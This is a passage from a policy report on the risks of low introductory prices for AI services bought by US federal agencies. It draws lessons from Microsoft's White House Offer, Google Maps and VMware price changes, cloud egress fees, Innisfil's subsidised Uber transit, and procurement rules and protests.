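The bill also becomes very uneven across users. Tracy Woo of Forrester warned in FedScoop that a few "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Suppose the agency's 1,000 heavy users run agents and the other 3,000 active users write short chats. At a 40% discount, the total is $3.02 million, and the heavy users, a tenth of the workforce, account for 96% of it. In the same article, Gartner complains that suppliers don't make clear how they count and bill tokens, which makes such a total hard to predict.

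The usage limits that GSA recommends protect the budget, but they leave any work beyond the limit unfunded. If this agency had set aside $1.5 million for the year and its supplier enforced that as a hard cap, the money would run out after about six months. The agents would stop, and so would the chat service unless the agency had given chat users a separate allowance. An office that had let its caseworkers go would then need more money within weeks, or its files would pile up.

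## What cloud computing and office software did to their customers' prices

The first AI renewals were only weeks old in late 2026, too recent to show how suppliers will treat agencies at the second or third renewal. Older technology markets offer some guidance. Microsoft, Google and Broadcom all found ways to charge established customers more, but Amazon cut its cloud storage price by about 85%, including for customers who would have found it hard to leave.

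### The White House Offer

In August 2021 President Biden asked the heads of large American technology companies to help protect the government from cyberattacks. In the recent SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal federal data, and some members of Congress wanted the government to depend less on the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. Microsoft also gave agencies on G3, its cheaper government license, free use of the advanced security tools in G5 for up to a year. Employees called this the White House Offer. ProPublica reconstructed it by interviewing eight former employees who had worked on it, most of whom spoke anonymously.

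Agencies had refused for years to upgrade to G5. Its retail price was nearly 60% above G3's, and many agencies already bought some of the same tools from other companies. The administration wanted Microsoft to include the security features in existing licenses. An executive told ProPublica that Microsoft would not consider giving them away permanently, so it offered a free period instead.

Earlier in 2021 Microsoft had announced a free year of a tool for investigating attacks, but fewer agencies took it up than the company wanted. Installing software and retraining staff takes work even when the license is free. So this time Microsoft also supplied free consultants, who worked inside the agencies, installed the products and trained employees. Former salespeople said this was meant to make the upgrades "sticky". The two-period pricing model takes the switching cost as given, but Microsoft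 spent money to raise it. A Microsoft vice president asked his staff to forecast which customers would be paying for G5 once the offer ended.

According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did too. Microsoft's salespeople also expected the upgrades to increase use of Azure, the company's cloud service, which charges for storage and computing power. An agency that accepted a free security upgrade could therefore end up paying a higher license fee and a growing usage bill.

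The offer also took business from Microsoft's rivals. Microsoft's salespeople advised agencies to save money by cancelling competing security products that G5 made redundant. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said an upgrade typically displaced half a dozen suppliers or more. Sondhi now works for a competitor, Trellix, so he has an interest in the matter, but executives at Trellix and Proofpoint said their companies had lost federal business. An agency that later wanted to leave G5 would have had to buy those products again and reinstall them.

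Microsoft disputes this account of its motives. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said its "sole goal" was to support an urgent request from the administration. He said nothing guaranteed later sales, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that they kept the upgrades because the products performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested several suppliers' products but did not name them. Procurement lawyers questioned whether agencies may accept free products and services on this scale.

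Lock-in could explain the renewals, but agencies may also have come to want the products. The SolarWinds hack had exposed weak defenses, a presidential order in May 2021 required better ones, and some agencies may have liked what they tried. The higher license fee was also not all extra cost, because agencies that cancelled other products stopped paying for them. Still, if leaving had been cheap, one might expect at least one military service to have left.

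A ProPublica reporter has since cited the White House Offer as a warning about the dollar AI deals. The two are directly connected for Microsoft's customers, because only agencies on G5 qualified when the company offered Copilot free in 2025. Agencies that had accepted the earlier upgrade and kept it were therefore eligible.

### Google's map prices

Many public websites show a Google map, for example of bus stops or polling places. The website requests the map through a programming interface, much as an agency's software calls an AI model, and Google charges by the number of requests. Until mid-2018 a website could load 25,000 maps a day for free, and each further thousand cost 50 cents. In July 2018 Google replaced the free allowance with a $200 monthly credit and raised the standard price of an interactive map to $7 per thousand loads. The credit covered about 28,000 loads a month, slightly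 more than the old allowance for one day.

Google's price per map load rose 14-fold, but for most websites that paid more, the loss of the free allowance mattered at least as much. A transit authority whose map drew 3,000 views a day had paid nothing before the change. Afterward, its 90,000 monthly views cost $630, or $430 after the credit. A public body could afford that, and less popular maps stayed free. Google announced the change in May, which gave customers more than two months' notice, compared with 20 days for OpenAI's new terms in 2026.

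Google had been less successful with an earlier attempt to charge for maps. In 2012 it began charging heavy users $4 per thousand map loads. Some well-known customers, including the app Foursquare, moved to maps based on OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain and anyone can use. Google cut the price to 50 cents within months. Customers could still switch to OpenStreetMap in 2018, but a website that also relied on Google for address search and directions had more to replace.

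### VMware under a new owner

VMware makes software that lets one physical server work as several virtual ones, and many organizations have built their data centers on it. The chip and software company Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023. Broadcom stopped selling perpetual licenses, which customers buy once and keep, and moved to subscriptions. It also combined products into bundles, so a customer who needed one product might have to pay for several.

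The best-documented case involving a public body is Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency responsible for national roads and waterways. According to ITdaily's *Court imposes penalty on Broadcom*, it had used VMware under a perpetual license for over fifteen years, with three-year support contracts. Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry* reports that Broadcom's new terms would have raised the agency's bill from €2.1 million to €4 million a year, and that the agency needed two to three years to move to other software. Rijkswaterstaat could legally keep running its existing software, but it could not do so safely without security fixes, which only Broadcom could supply.

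A Dutch court ordered Broadcom to provide Rijkswaterstaat, a public agency, with fixes, updates and technical support at a fair price for up to two years while the agency moved off Broadcom's products. If Broadcom refuses, it faces a penalty of €250,000 a day, up to €25 million. Although Rijkswaterstaat had already decided to leave, accepting the new terms for the whole move would have cost it €3.8 million to €5.7 million more than it paid before.

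Other customers report much larger increases. Techzine's *License fees 8 to 15 times higher* reports increases of that size for European users, citing the European Cloud Competition Observatory (ECCO), a monitoring group. The affected organizations include hospitals and public services, according to IT Brew's *Broadcom VMware's software licensing practices continue to be critical, watchdog reports* (2025). The American telephone company AT&T, which took Broadcom to court over the new terms, reported an increase of 1,050%, or eleven and a half times the old price. ECCO's findings rest largely on the experience of European cloud companies that buy VMware licenses, so both sets of figures come from customers in conflict with Broadcom. They may also compare different sets of products. Rijkswaterstaat's near-doubling is probably a better guide to what a public body might face.

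Moving away from VMware was just as hard before Broadcom bought the company, but the previous owner had charged customers less than they would have paid to avoid moving. A supplier may hold its prices down to protect its reputation or attract new customers, and a new owner may care more about revenue from existing ones. Rijkswaterstaat's fifteen years of acceptable terms therefore did little to predict the terms Broadcom would offer.

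### Cheaper cloud storage

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched its main storage service, S3, in March 2006. The table shows S3's standard price for the first block of data, based on AWSInsider's *AWS S3 Hits 10 Year Mark* (2016), AWS (2012) and FinOps Weekly's *The Cloud’s New Normal*.

| Date | Price per gigabyte per month |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | $0.15 |
| November 2012 | $0.125 |
| December 2012 | $0.095 |
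| March 2016 | $0.03 |
| Since December 2016 | $0.023 |

Storing 10,000 gigabytes cost $1,500 a month at the launch price and costs $230 now. The 2012 cut was 24% to 28% for most volumes, and AWS applied it automatically. Customers with years of data in the service received the same reduction as new ones.

Several conditions helped customers. AWS published one price for everyone, so any cut for new customers also applied to existing ones. The market was growing fast, and equipment was getting cheaper. FinOps Weekly, a trade newsletter, adds that the early cuts were large because the early prices were high. AWS did not launch storage at a promotional price, so it had no discount to withdraw.

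The standard price fell by an average of about 16% a year until December 2016 and has not changed in the ten years since. Customers can still save by using cheaper storage for data they rarely need. AWS says one service that automatically moves data between storage tiers has saved customers more than $6 billion.

### What it costs to leave a cloud

Storage became much cheaper, but the egress fees that cloud customers pay to move their data out did not. *Appendix M* of an investigation by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that AWS, Microsoft and Google left their standard list prices for egress largely unchanged in the five years to early 2024. New customers are likely to compare storage prices closely and give less thought to a fee they may never incur, so competition does less to lower it.

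The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic infrastructure, and for years both had earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return their investors require. Prices had risen for some services and fallen for others. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, but it did not claim that prices were 5% too high.

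Both companies rejected the findings. AWS said the decision disregarded "clear evidence of robust competition", and Microsoft said the market had never been so dynamic, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). A low switching rate can mean that customers are satisfied. Years of high returns are harder to explain if competition is strong, although a better product can also produce them.

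Egress fees are probably a small part of the barrier for most customers. The CMA estimated that moving all their data out once, at list price, would cost UK customers an average of less than 10% of one year's cloud spending, or less than 5% a year if spread over a typical three-year contract. The percentage was higher for small customers, and a few customers would have paid far more than the average. Microsoft and AWS objected that many customers negotiate discounts, and the CMA replied that its method may also understate the cost for data-heavy work. A one-time fee seems unlikely to explain on its own why more than 99% of customers stay each year. The CMA also identified technical differences between clouds and staff who know only one cloud as barriers to switching.

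Customers can also tie themselves to a provider by committing to a minimum spend in return for a discount. The *Cloud services market study final report* from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, warned that the structure of these discounts can encourage customers to use a single provider. The CMA later concluded that rivals could profitably compete with the discounts and that the discounts did not harm competition in their current form. It reached a similar conclusion about free cloud credits, the closest equivalent to the dollar AI offers. Smaller providers may be unable to match the credits, however, and the CMA said the credits could become harmful if their value grew.

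Microsoft's software licenses can also make rival clouds more expensive. Many organizations need Microsoft products such as Windows Server and its SQL Server database, whichever cloud they use. For some of these products, Microsoft charges AWS and Google more than it charges some of its own cloud customers. Both rivals pass at least part of the cost on to their customers. For a public body that depends on Microsoft software, the licenses may therefore cancel out the savings from choosing a cheaper rival cloud.

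### The UK's remedies

The CMA's investigators recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that the board decided in March 2026 to rely on voluntary changes for cloud services. Both companies agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch even a single service, and to write this into contracts. Customers get at least 180 days to move their data, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. The companies also agreed to charge no more than cost when a customer moves data between clouds it uses at the same time, a change that new European Union rules were already driving.

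Competitors had mixed views of the deal. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, the chief executive of Civo, a British cloud company, said voluntary arrangements would have no real impact. In October 2026, the CMA said in *Business software and cloud services* that further steps could improve choice. It has not yet shown whether more customers are switching.

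Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing, so the CMA's board opened a separate investigation into its business software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would give Microsoft strategic market status for that software, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Ofcom began studying the cloud market in October 2022, and UK customers then waited about three and a half years before they were promised a contractual right to move their data for free. An agency that has to renew an AI contract next year can't wait that long for a regulator to act.

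### Which of these conditions AI services share

| Case | Main cause | Effect on the customer | Does AI share the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Offer | Free trial and bundling | License nearly 60% dearer at retail after the free period | Yes |
| Google Maps | Free allowance cut after adoption | From $0.50 to $7 per thousand loads | Yes, for programming access |
| VMware | Change of owner, then bundling | Near-doubling for Rijkswaterstaat | Not so far, but it could happen |
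| Moving data between clouds | Exit fee | Average one-time cost under 10% of annual spending | Hardly, for chat |
| Cloud storage | Falling costs and one published price | About 85% cheaper since 2006 | Yes, for token prices |

The dollar AI offers were effectively free trials, but agencies could take several at once. Many agencies now have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whereas the White House Offer encouraged agencies to remove rival products. Having alternatives makes it easier to refuse a price increase, at least for chat.

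Suppliers already bundle AI with other products. Microsoft sells Copilot inside its office software, and Google's offer to agencies combines Gemini with a discount on its cloud. An agency may find it hard to compare a bundle with a separate AI service, because part of the price covers email, documents or storage that it needs anyway. The CMA cited the spread of AI into workplace software as a reason to investigate Microsoft now, before customers have settled on a supplier.

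No AI supplier in the OneGov program has yet treated its customers as Broadcom treated VMware's. But any AI company could be bought, or its current investors could press it to earn more from each customer. An agency using that company's hosted model would then lack an option that the Dutch agency Rijkswaterstaat had, which was to keep running its software without a new contract.

Abolishing egress fees would do almost nothing to help an agency leave an AI chat service, because text takes up so little space. In the earlier example, the agency's 4,000 active users produce about 55 billion tokens of short chats a year, or about 220 gigabytes at roughly four bytes per token. Even at Amazon's 2006 transfer price of 20 cents per gigabyte, moving that data would cost $44, a tiny part of the estimated $840,000 for changing chat supplier.

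Token pricing has much in common with cloud storage pricing, although the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling far faster than storage prices ever did. The OpenAI and Anthropic discounts apply to published list prices, so if a supplier cuts its list price, agencies should get the reduction without negotiating, as storage customers did in 2012. An agency with its own fixed-rate contract may not get it. Neither arrangement guarantees further cuts, and storage customers have not had one in ten years.

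AI may also reduce switching costs. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of changing clouds, "at least to a degree". These tools could also help an agency rebuild its own agents on another supplier's model, which is the most expensive part of a difficult switch. Security approval and staff retraining would still take time.

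## What ride-hailing subsidies did to riders and to towns that relied on them

Moving off a cloud provider can take years, but a passenger with both apps can switch from Uber to Lyft in seconds. Even so, fares rose after investors stopped covering the two companies' losses. Innisfil, a Canadian town that subsidized Uber trips instead of starting a bus service, shows how a public body can come to depend on a service even when it is free to stop using it.

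### Fares that investors helped to pay

In the 2010s Uber and Lyft spent heavily on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers, and investors covered the losses. Uber's 2019 IPO prospectus reported an operating loss of $3.0 billion for 2016. Customers paid $19.2 billion for rides and food deliveries that year, so Uber lost about $16 for every $100 they paid. In 2018 its operating loss was again $3.0 billion, but customers paid $49.8 billion, so the loss fell to about $6 per $100. Lyft's prospectus reported a 2018 loss of $911 million on $8.1 billion of bookings, or about $11 per $100.

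Hubert Horan, a transport industry analyst, estimated a much larger subsidy. He calculated that Uber's passengers paid only 41% of the cost of their trips in 2015. But he compared Uber's losses with the revenue it kept after paying drivers, and the subsidy was considerably smaller as a share of full fares. The company-wide averages are also limited because they include spending on driverless car research and hide differences between cities.

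### What happened to fares

Rakuten Intelligence, a firm that analyzed shoppers' email receipts, found that the average American ride cost 92% more in July 2021 than in January 2018. Consumer prices rose about 10% over the same period.

The end of the subsidies probably explains only a small part of that increase. Based on 2018 figures, Uber could have covered its whole loss by charging about 6% more, and Lyft by charging about 11% more, if no customers had left. Drivers were also scarce in 2021 after a year of the pandemic, and Uber announced $250 million in incentives to bring them back. New York introduced a surcharge on rides and a minimum pay rate for drivers in 2019. The average receipt also rises when people take longer trips.

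Singapore provides cleaner evidence, from before the pandemic. Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to its rival Grab in March 2018, and Singapore's competition regulator found that Grab's fares, net of promotions, then rose by 10% to 15%. Passengers could still easily delete the Grab app, but they could no longer switch to Uber.

Taxis, the older alternative, had also declined. Trips in New York's yellow taxis fell from about 165 million in 2014 to about 84 million in 2019. New competitors can still appear, because a ride-hailing company needs drivers but no cars of its own. When U-Ride took over its rival Y-Drive in Peterborough, Ontario, a third company was already recruiting local drivers (Bates, 2026, *Peterborough’s rideshare market shifts as U-Ride acquires Y-Drive*).

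### Innisfil chooses Uber over a bus

Innisfil is about 100 kilometers north of Toronto and had almost 40,000 residents, many of them in rural areas. A 2015 study for the town considered one or two buses. In May 2017 the town began paying part of the fare for Uber trips instead. Riders paid a flat $3 to $5 to reach certain destinations, later called hubs, such as the town hall and commuter bus stops. The town took $5 off the fare for other trips. All amounts for Innisfil are in Canadian dollars.

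| Year | Trips | Cost to the town | Cost per trip | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, from May | About 26,000 | $150,000 | Under $6 | About $100,000 |
| 2018 | 85,900 | $640,000 | $7.45 | About $500,000 |
| 2019 | About 102,000 | About $845,000 | $8.25 | $900,000 |
| 2020 | 52,000 | $595,000 | $11.45 | Not published |
| 2021 | 63,000 | $732,000 | $11.60 | $710,000 |
| 2022 | 94,902 | $826,000 | $8.70 | $870,000 |
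| 2023 | 132,530 | $1.4 million | $10.56 | $928,000 |
| 2024 | 172,868 | $1.8 million | $10.40 | $1.2 million |

The costs for 2017 and 2018 come from iPhone in Canada's *Innisfil, Ontario’s Subsidized Uber Service Sees Price Hike, Discount Reduction*, and the budgets for those years are based on the overspending Roth (2019) reported. *Sustainability, Scalability and Resiliency of the Town of Innisfil Mobility-on-Demand Experiment* (Weigl, Sperling and colleagues, 2022) is the source for the cost per trip in 2019 and 2020. Most later figures come from the Town of Innisfil's *10-Year Transit Master Plan* (2026).

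The town got a lot of transport for its money. The 2015 study forecast that two buses would carry an average of 37,000 passengers a year. Uber carried more than twice that in 2018, and it ran day and night across the whole town. *Innisfil Transit System Performance* (Sweet, Mitra and Benaroya, 2021) estimates that the proposed buses could have served at most 37% of the Uber trips. Forecasts of what buses would have cost range from $188,000 a year to the $1 million that Roth reported, so it is hard to say how much the town saved or overspent. But a bus costs roughly the same to run whether it is full or empty, whereas the Uber bill grew with every passenger.

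### A larger bill at the same price

Between 2023 and 2024 the town's bill rose by about $400,000, even though the cost per trip fell slightly. According to InnisfilToday, the number of riders rose by nearly 1,300 to 8,457. Each took about 20 trips on average, up from about 18. Because of both increases, the town spent 50% more on the service than it had budgeted.

Uber's price seems to have played little part over the longer period either. The average full price of a trip, including the rider's share, was $16.82 from May 2017 to February 2020, according to Sweet and colleagues, and $16.54 in 2024, according to the master plan. These figures come from different analyses and the mix of trips changed, but they show no sign of the steep increase that Rakuten found in the United States.

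The town's own fare design raised its cost per trip. For a hub trip, the rider paid a flat fare however long the journey, and the town paid the rest. As riders took more of these trips, the town's share grew. Sweet and colleagues found that the public subsidy rose from under $6 a trip to about $11 by early 2020, while the full price rose by only about a dollar. Their figures are higher than the town's for 2019, but both show the subsidy rising. According to the master plan, some riders reportedly booked two trips, one to a hub and one onward, to pay less. The second trip added another base fare to the cost.

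Better service also cost the town more. In 2022 drivers completed only 74% of requested trips, according to BradfordToday. InnisfilToday's *Record rides drove up cost for Innisfil Transit last year, town says* reports that the rate rose by 18 percentage points in 2023. Completed trips grew by 40%, which implies that requests grew by only about 12%. Some of the 2022 requests may have been repeat attempts by the same person, but much of the extra cost in 2023 probably came from drivers accepting trips that residents already wanted.

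Because the town paid by the trip, its bill fell by about $250,000 in 2020 as people stayed at home during the pandemic. The cost per trip was higher that year, which Weigl and colleagues attribute mainly to free and heavily discounted rides for essential workers.

### Fare increases and trip limits

In April 2019 the town raised its flat fares by $1, cut the discount on other trips from $5 to $4 and limited each rider to 30 subsidized trips a month, though riders could apply for exemptions. A councillor said the town needed the limit because young people were using $3 rides to get drinks from Starbucks.

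The limit also affected people who had no other way to travel. *'Uber Was Supposed To Be Our Public Transit'* describes Holley Hudson, a 20-year-old daycare worker who did not drive and had used Uber three days a week to reach her college placements. Traveling there and back three days a week takes about 26 trips a month, which would leave her four for everything else.

In July 2019 Roth reported a forecast that the service would cost $1.2 million that year. It ended up costing about $845,000, which was within the budget, so the restrictions may have saved more than the town expected. Trips still rose by about 19%.

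Innisfil changed its fares again on 1 July 2026. A single rider now pays at least $3.25, and the town pays up to $10 of the rest (Town of Innisfil, *Innisfil Transit changes to a distance-based pricing structure*). The monthly limit rose to 50 trips. If a trip costs more than $13.25, the rider pays any further increase. The town's planning manager had put its subsidy for a trip to or from Barrie South, a commuter rail station, at about $17. Riders paid a flat fare of about $6, so the trip cost about $23 in total, and a rider would now pay about $13 of that.

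At the same time, Uber ended its own discount for teenagers, which had offered up to 90% off until 30 June 2026. The Town of Innisfil says it had no control over that decision. On 1 July the town took on part of the cost by paying for up to ten teen trips a month, in a pilot that runs until March 2027.

The town also had trouble checking what it was paying for. The master plan found that some ordinary Uber trips cost less than the equivalent subsidized trips, even though subsidized riders could be asked to share a car, which should have made their trips cheaper. Uber explained that the town's service ran on an older pricing and routing system, which the town had not known at first.

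### Buses after all

Innisfil's council adopted the ten-year plan in April 2026, according to the town's *Transit Master Plan* page. The plan calls for contracted buses on the busiest routes and keeps Uber for rural areas and quiet hours. Weekday Uber trips between Barrie South and Alcona, the town's largest settlement, from 11 a.m. to 6 p.m. cost $261,766 in 2024, and the plan estimates that a bus would have cost $186,733.

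Under the plan, the town's cost per trip is expected to fall from $10.40 to $7.78 by 2035, while annual trips rise from 173,000 to 433,000. The total cost would still grow by almost 90%, to about $3.4 million. The town will introduce the buses in stages, depending on passenger numbers and on developments such as a new rail station in Innisfil.

Pinellas County in Florida still runs its buses, and since 2015 it has subsidized Uber trips to and from 26 bus stops. Wilson, a city of about 50,000 in North Carolina, replaced its fixed bus routes in September 2020 with shared rides from the company Via, at a flat fare of $1.50. If Uber raised its prices, Pinellas could cut the subsidy without affecting most of its bus network. Wilson would have to pay Via more, find another operator or rebuild a bus service if Via raised its prices.

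### Dependence without lock-in

When Innisfil's costs became a problem, the town had no comparable service to replace Uber. It had not built a bus service in 2017, and thousands of residents had since arranged their travel around Uber. This was not lock-in in the usual sense, where a better offer exists but moving to it costs too much. Innisfil renewed the partnership a year at a time and owned no vehicles that worked only with Uber.

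Grab could raise its fares once Uber had left Singapore, even though switching to another service would have taken its passengers almost no effort or money. Uber does not appear to have done the same in Innisfil, where the price per trip hardly changed. The town was still exposed to decisions it did not control, such as ending the teen discount.

An agency that uses several chat services can switch between them, as a passenger switches between ride-hailing apps. But if it has let go of the staff who could do the work without AI, its position is like Wilson's after the city gave up its bus routes.

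Innisfil's budget problem applies most directly to AI billed by use. An agency can limit each person's use, as Innisfil did, but the limit will fall hardest on the people who rely on the tool most.

The comparison between ride-hailing and AI fails on costs. Uber passed on more than three-quarters of what its customers paid in 2018, mainly to drivers and restaurants. A better app doesn't remove the need for a driver, so fares can't fall far unless driverless cars take over. The cost of a given AI capability has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. Innisfil would have needed a 23% drop in its cost per trip to keep its 2024 bill at the previous year's level. An agency buying AI can get a reduction of that size within weeks if a cheaper model does the same job.

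## What procurement and competition law says about very low offers

No US purchasing rule stops an agency from paying a dollar for a service that would normally cost millions. Most of the rules exist to keep agencies from overpaying or favoring one company, and a one-dollar price isn't an overpayment. The rules that deal with what happens after the year at that price mostly set out what agencies should ask for, and the agency still has to get those terms into the contract.

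### Free services

The Antideficiency Act keeps federal agencies from spending more than Congress has given them. It also bars officials from accepting "voluntary services", except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress wanted to stop people from working for the government without pay and then claiming compensation later.

A company can still provide a free service if it agrees in writing, in advance, that it will never claim payment. Lawyers call such a service gratuitous rather than voluntary. The Attorney General accepted the distinction in 1913, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has followed it since. In 2007 GAO approved contracts under which event planners charged the government nothing and collected their fees from others.

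Microsoft could therefore give agencies a free year of Copilot if it waived payment in writing. The ban hardly affects the offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because an order for a dollar or less is an ordinary contract with a very small price. The legality of free consultants, like those in Microsoft's White House Offer, is more doubtful, since an agency generally needs legal authority to accept gifts that add to its budget. In either case, a waiver covers only the free period and does not limit the price afterward.

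### Buying-in

In the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) describes "buying-in" as offering a price below expected cost while planning to recover the loss from the government later. The supplier might recover it by raising the contract price after the award, for example through overpriced changes, or by winning follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

By the earlier rough estimate, serving an agency with 4,000 active users would cost the supplier about $432,000 a year, so the dollar offers were almost certainly below cost. It is much harder to establish what the supplier expected to happen next. A company that wanted a well-known customer, or more usage at its ordinary prices, was not buying in. It is also hard to describe the token discounts that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in autumn 2026 as artificially high prices.

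The remedy might not apply even to a clear case of buying-in. *3.501-2 General* requires contracting officers to make sure that the supplier does not recover its losses through change orders or through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis". Cost analysis means examining what the supplier spends. When agencies buy commercial products such as ChatGPT, they normally compare prices instead, and the law exempts the supplier from providing certified cost data. The duty therefore usually won't cover the renewal of a chat service.

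Under the same section, agencies "should" also seek a price commitment covering as much of the program as is practical. They can get one through a multiyear contract or through priced options, which let the agency buy more later at a price fixed now. The advice is not binding, but an agency that followed it in August 2025 would have asked for its second-year price before accepting the first-year price.

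The government's recent rewrite of the FAR keeps this guidance almost word for word, still numbered 3.501 in the *FAR Overhaul* text for Part 3. According to OMB (2026), the White House budget office, agencies began using the rewritten rules in 2025 through temporary, authorized departures from the regulation, called deviations. On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, proposed permanent versions of several parts, including Part 3. The main changes to Part 3 listed in Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* concern how agencies handle suppliers' confidential information, not buying-in.

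The FAR's buying-in guidance could eventually lapse. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes a proposal under which any FAR section that no statute requires would expire after four years unless the council renewed it. This would apparently apply to the buying-in guidance, which does not appear to rest on a statute.

### Price checks and renewals without competition

A contracting officer must find that a price is fair and reasonable, meaning not too high, before agreeing to it. For products on the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA makes this finding when it adds them to the catalogue, and the ordering agency can usually rely on it. Agencies use a separate check, called price realism, to identify prices so low that the supplier may not understand the work or be able to do it. On a fixed-price contract, an agency can use that check only if it told bidders in advance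 that it would. GAO has long held that agencies may accept a below-cost offer on such a contract.

The check is also weak at renewal. If other customers pay list price, an agency paying 40% less appears to have a good deal, and the contracting officer does not have to ask what the service costs to supply. The agency could therefore pass every price check and still pay a markup that the supplier can charge because switching is hard.

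The limits on sole-source awards have more force. Federal law requires full and open competition unless an exception applies, and an agency that uses an exception must normally justify it in writing. The usual exception for software is that only one company can meet the agency's need. An agency may not skip competition because it failed to plan ahead. This rule is awkward for HHS, which knew for a year that its $1 price would end and then announced a sole-source award in October 2026 to keep the service running.

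Switching costs can sometimes justify staying with a supplier. An agency may treat the original maker of a major system or highly specialized equipment as the only source if switching would duplicate substantial costs that competition would not recover. A general chat service hardly fits that description. The Schedule has had a looser exception for a "logical follow-on" to an earlier order that the agency competed properly. An agency that collected quotes for a one-dollar order might therefore use that order to justify a much larger one from the same supplier without collecting quotes again.

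The proposed FAR rewrite would simplify the competition rules without changing their substance, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). But Schwabe explains that it would direct agencies to look first at commercial products on existing government-wide contracts. More agencies would then start their search for AI with the contracts GSA has already negotiated.

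### The Ask Sage protests

In August 2025, Ask Sage, a competing AI company, tried to stop the dollar offers by protesting the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements at GAO, which decides disputes over federal contract awards. It protested the Google arrangement soon afterward.

According to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025), Ask Sage made the same basic objections in each of its protests. It said the services did not meet federal security requirements and that the deals broke the pricing rules for commercial products, got around the competition rules, risked locking agencies in and contradicted GSA's own OneGov strategy. In the OpenAI case, it argued that an unlimited license for a dollar was not normal commercial practice and would hinder later competition. It asked GSA to terminate that part of the contract immediately.

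GAO dismissed the protests over the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether the protests' claims were true. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the decision on the OpenAI offer, explains that GSA had added ChatGPT to the reseller Carahsoft's contract in June 2024 and later created the $1 offer by changing the price list. GAO reviews contract awards but generally leaves changes to existing contracts to the agencies that manage them.

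Ask Sage tried to use an exception for changes so large that they go beyond the original contract, but only a company that could bid for the contract itself can make that argument. Ask Sage sold its own product through the same Carahsoft contract, alongside more than 300 other companies, so GAO considered it a supplier to the contractor, not a competing bidder. Its lost sales did not count as a direct enough interest.

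The dismissals mean that a low price added to an existing contract can be available across the government, and a rival that sells through a reseller can't challenge it at GAO. A company with its own Schedule contract might get further, but it would still have to show that cutting the price of a product already in the catalogue changed the scope of the contract, which seems difficult.

### What OMB tells agencies to ask for

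OMB's memorandum M-25-22, issued on 3 April 2025, is the main government-wide instruction on buying AI, and it deals with lock-in more directly than the FAR does. Agencies should use their solicitations to encourage suppliers to offer knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licensing terms and transparent prices. The contract should address privacy, lock-in, and ownership of data and intellectual property. It must also make clear that suppliers may not train commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. If the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should work with the supplier to carry out the terms on rights and data.

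M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued from about the start of October 2025, after some agencies had already ordered under the dollar offers in August or September. It binds only agencies, so a supplier owes an agency a usable export of its data only if the contract includes one, and the memorandum doesn't set a minimum. Price transparency lets the agency see how the supplier charges, which helps somewhat with budgeting but doesn't limit the rate.

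GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows how far practice can fall short of such instructions. GAO examined 13 AI purchases, covering 44 contracts and agreements, at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA. It did not choose the purchases to be representative, and it finalized most of its evidence before agencies had much experience with M-25-22.

Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, told GAO that they found AI costs hard to understand. The Army received one proposal to license targeting software for its new combat vehicles at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year. It rejected the offer and looked for a cheaper license, which it could do because it had asked about the recurring fee before installing the software across a fleet. Officials on another Army project said that buyers often count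 the cost of training a model but forget the cost of the computing needed to keep it running.

Some agencies have acquired AI without deciding to buy it. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot GSA had not asked for. GAO notes that suppliers can deliver new features quickly this way, but that an agency without contract terms for AI runs a greater risk of unexpected costs.

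Existing contracts involve a similar trade-off. Veterans Affairs officials said an ordinary contract could take two years to award. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get an AI tool for disaster planning in time, but this limited the terms the agency could add, and it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. An agency that orders through OneGov also gains speed but has to work largely with terms someone else negotiated.

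GSA itself chose usage pricing for USAi, its AI platform, because it expected most employees to use it only lightly.

None of the four agencies had a formal process for recording lessons from AI purchases, so an office that had negotiated good exit terms had no routine way to pass them on. All four agreed to create such a process.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA has tried to put some of OMB's requests into standard contract language. It circulated early drafts of an AI clause in January and March 2026, published a revised draft in June and issued the clause around 1 October. GSA issued it as a deviation, so it can apply before a formal rulemaking is complete. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately, while *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave its effective date as 19 October.

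The June draft went well beyond the memorandum. The terms below come from that draft, which GSA changed at industry's request before issuing the clause, so an agency should check each term against the version in its contract.

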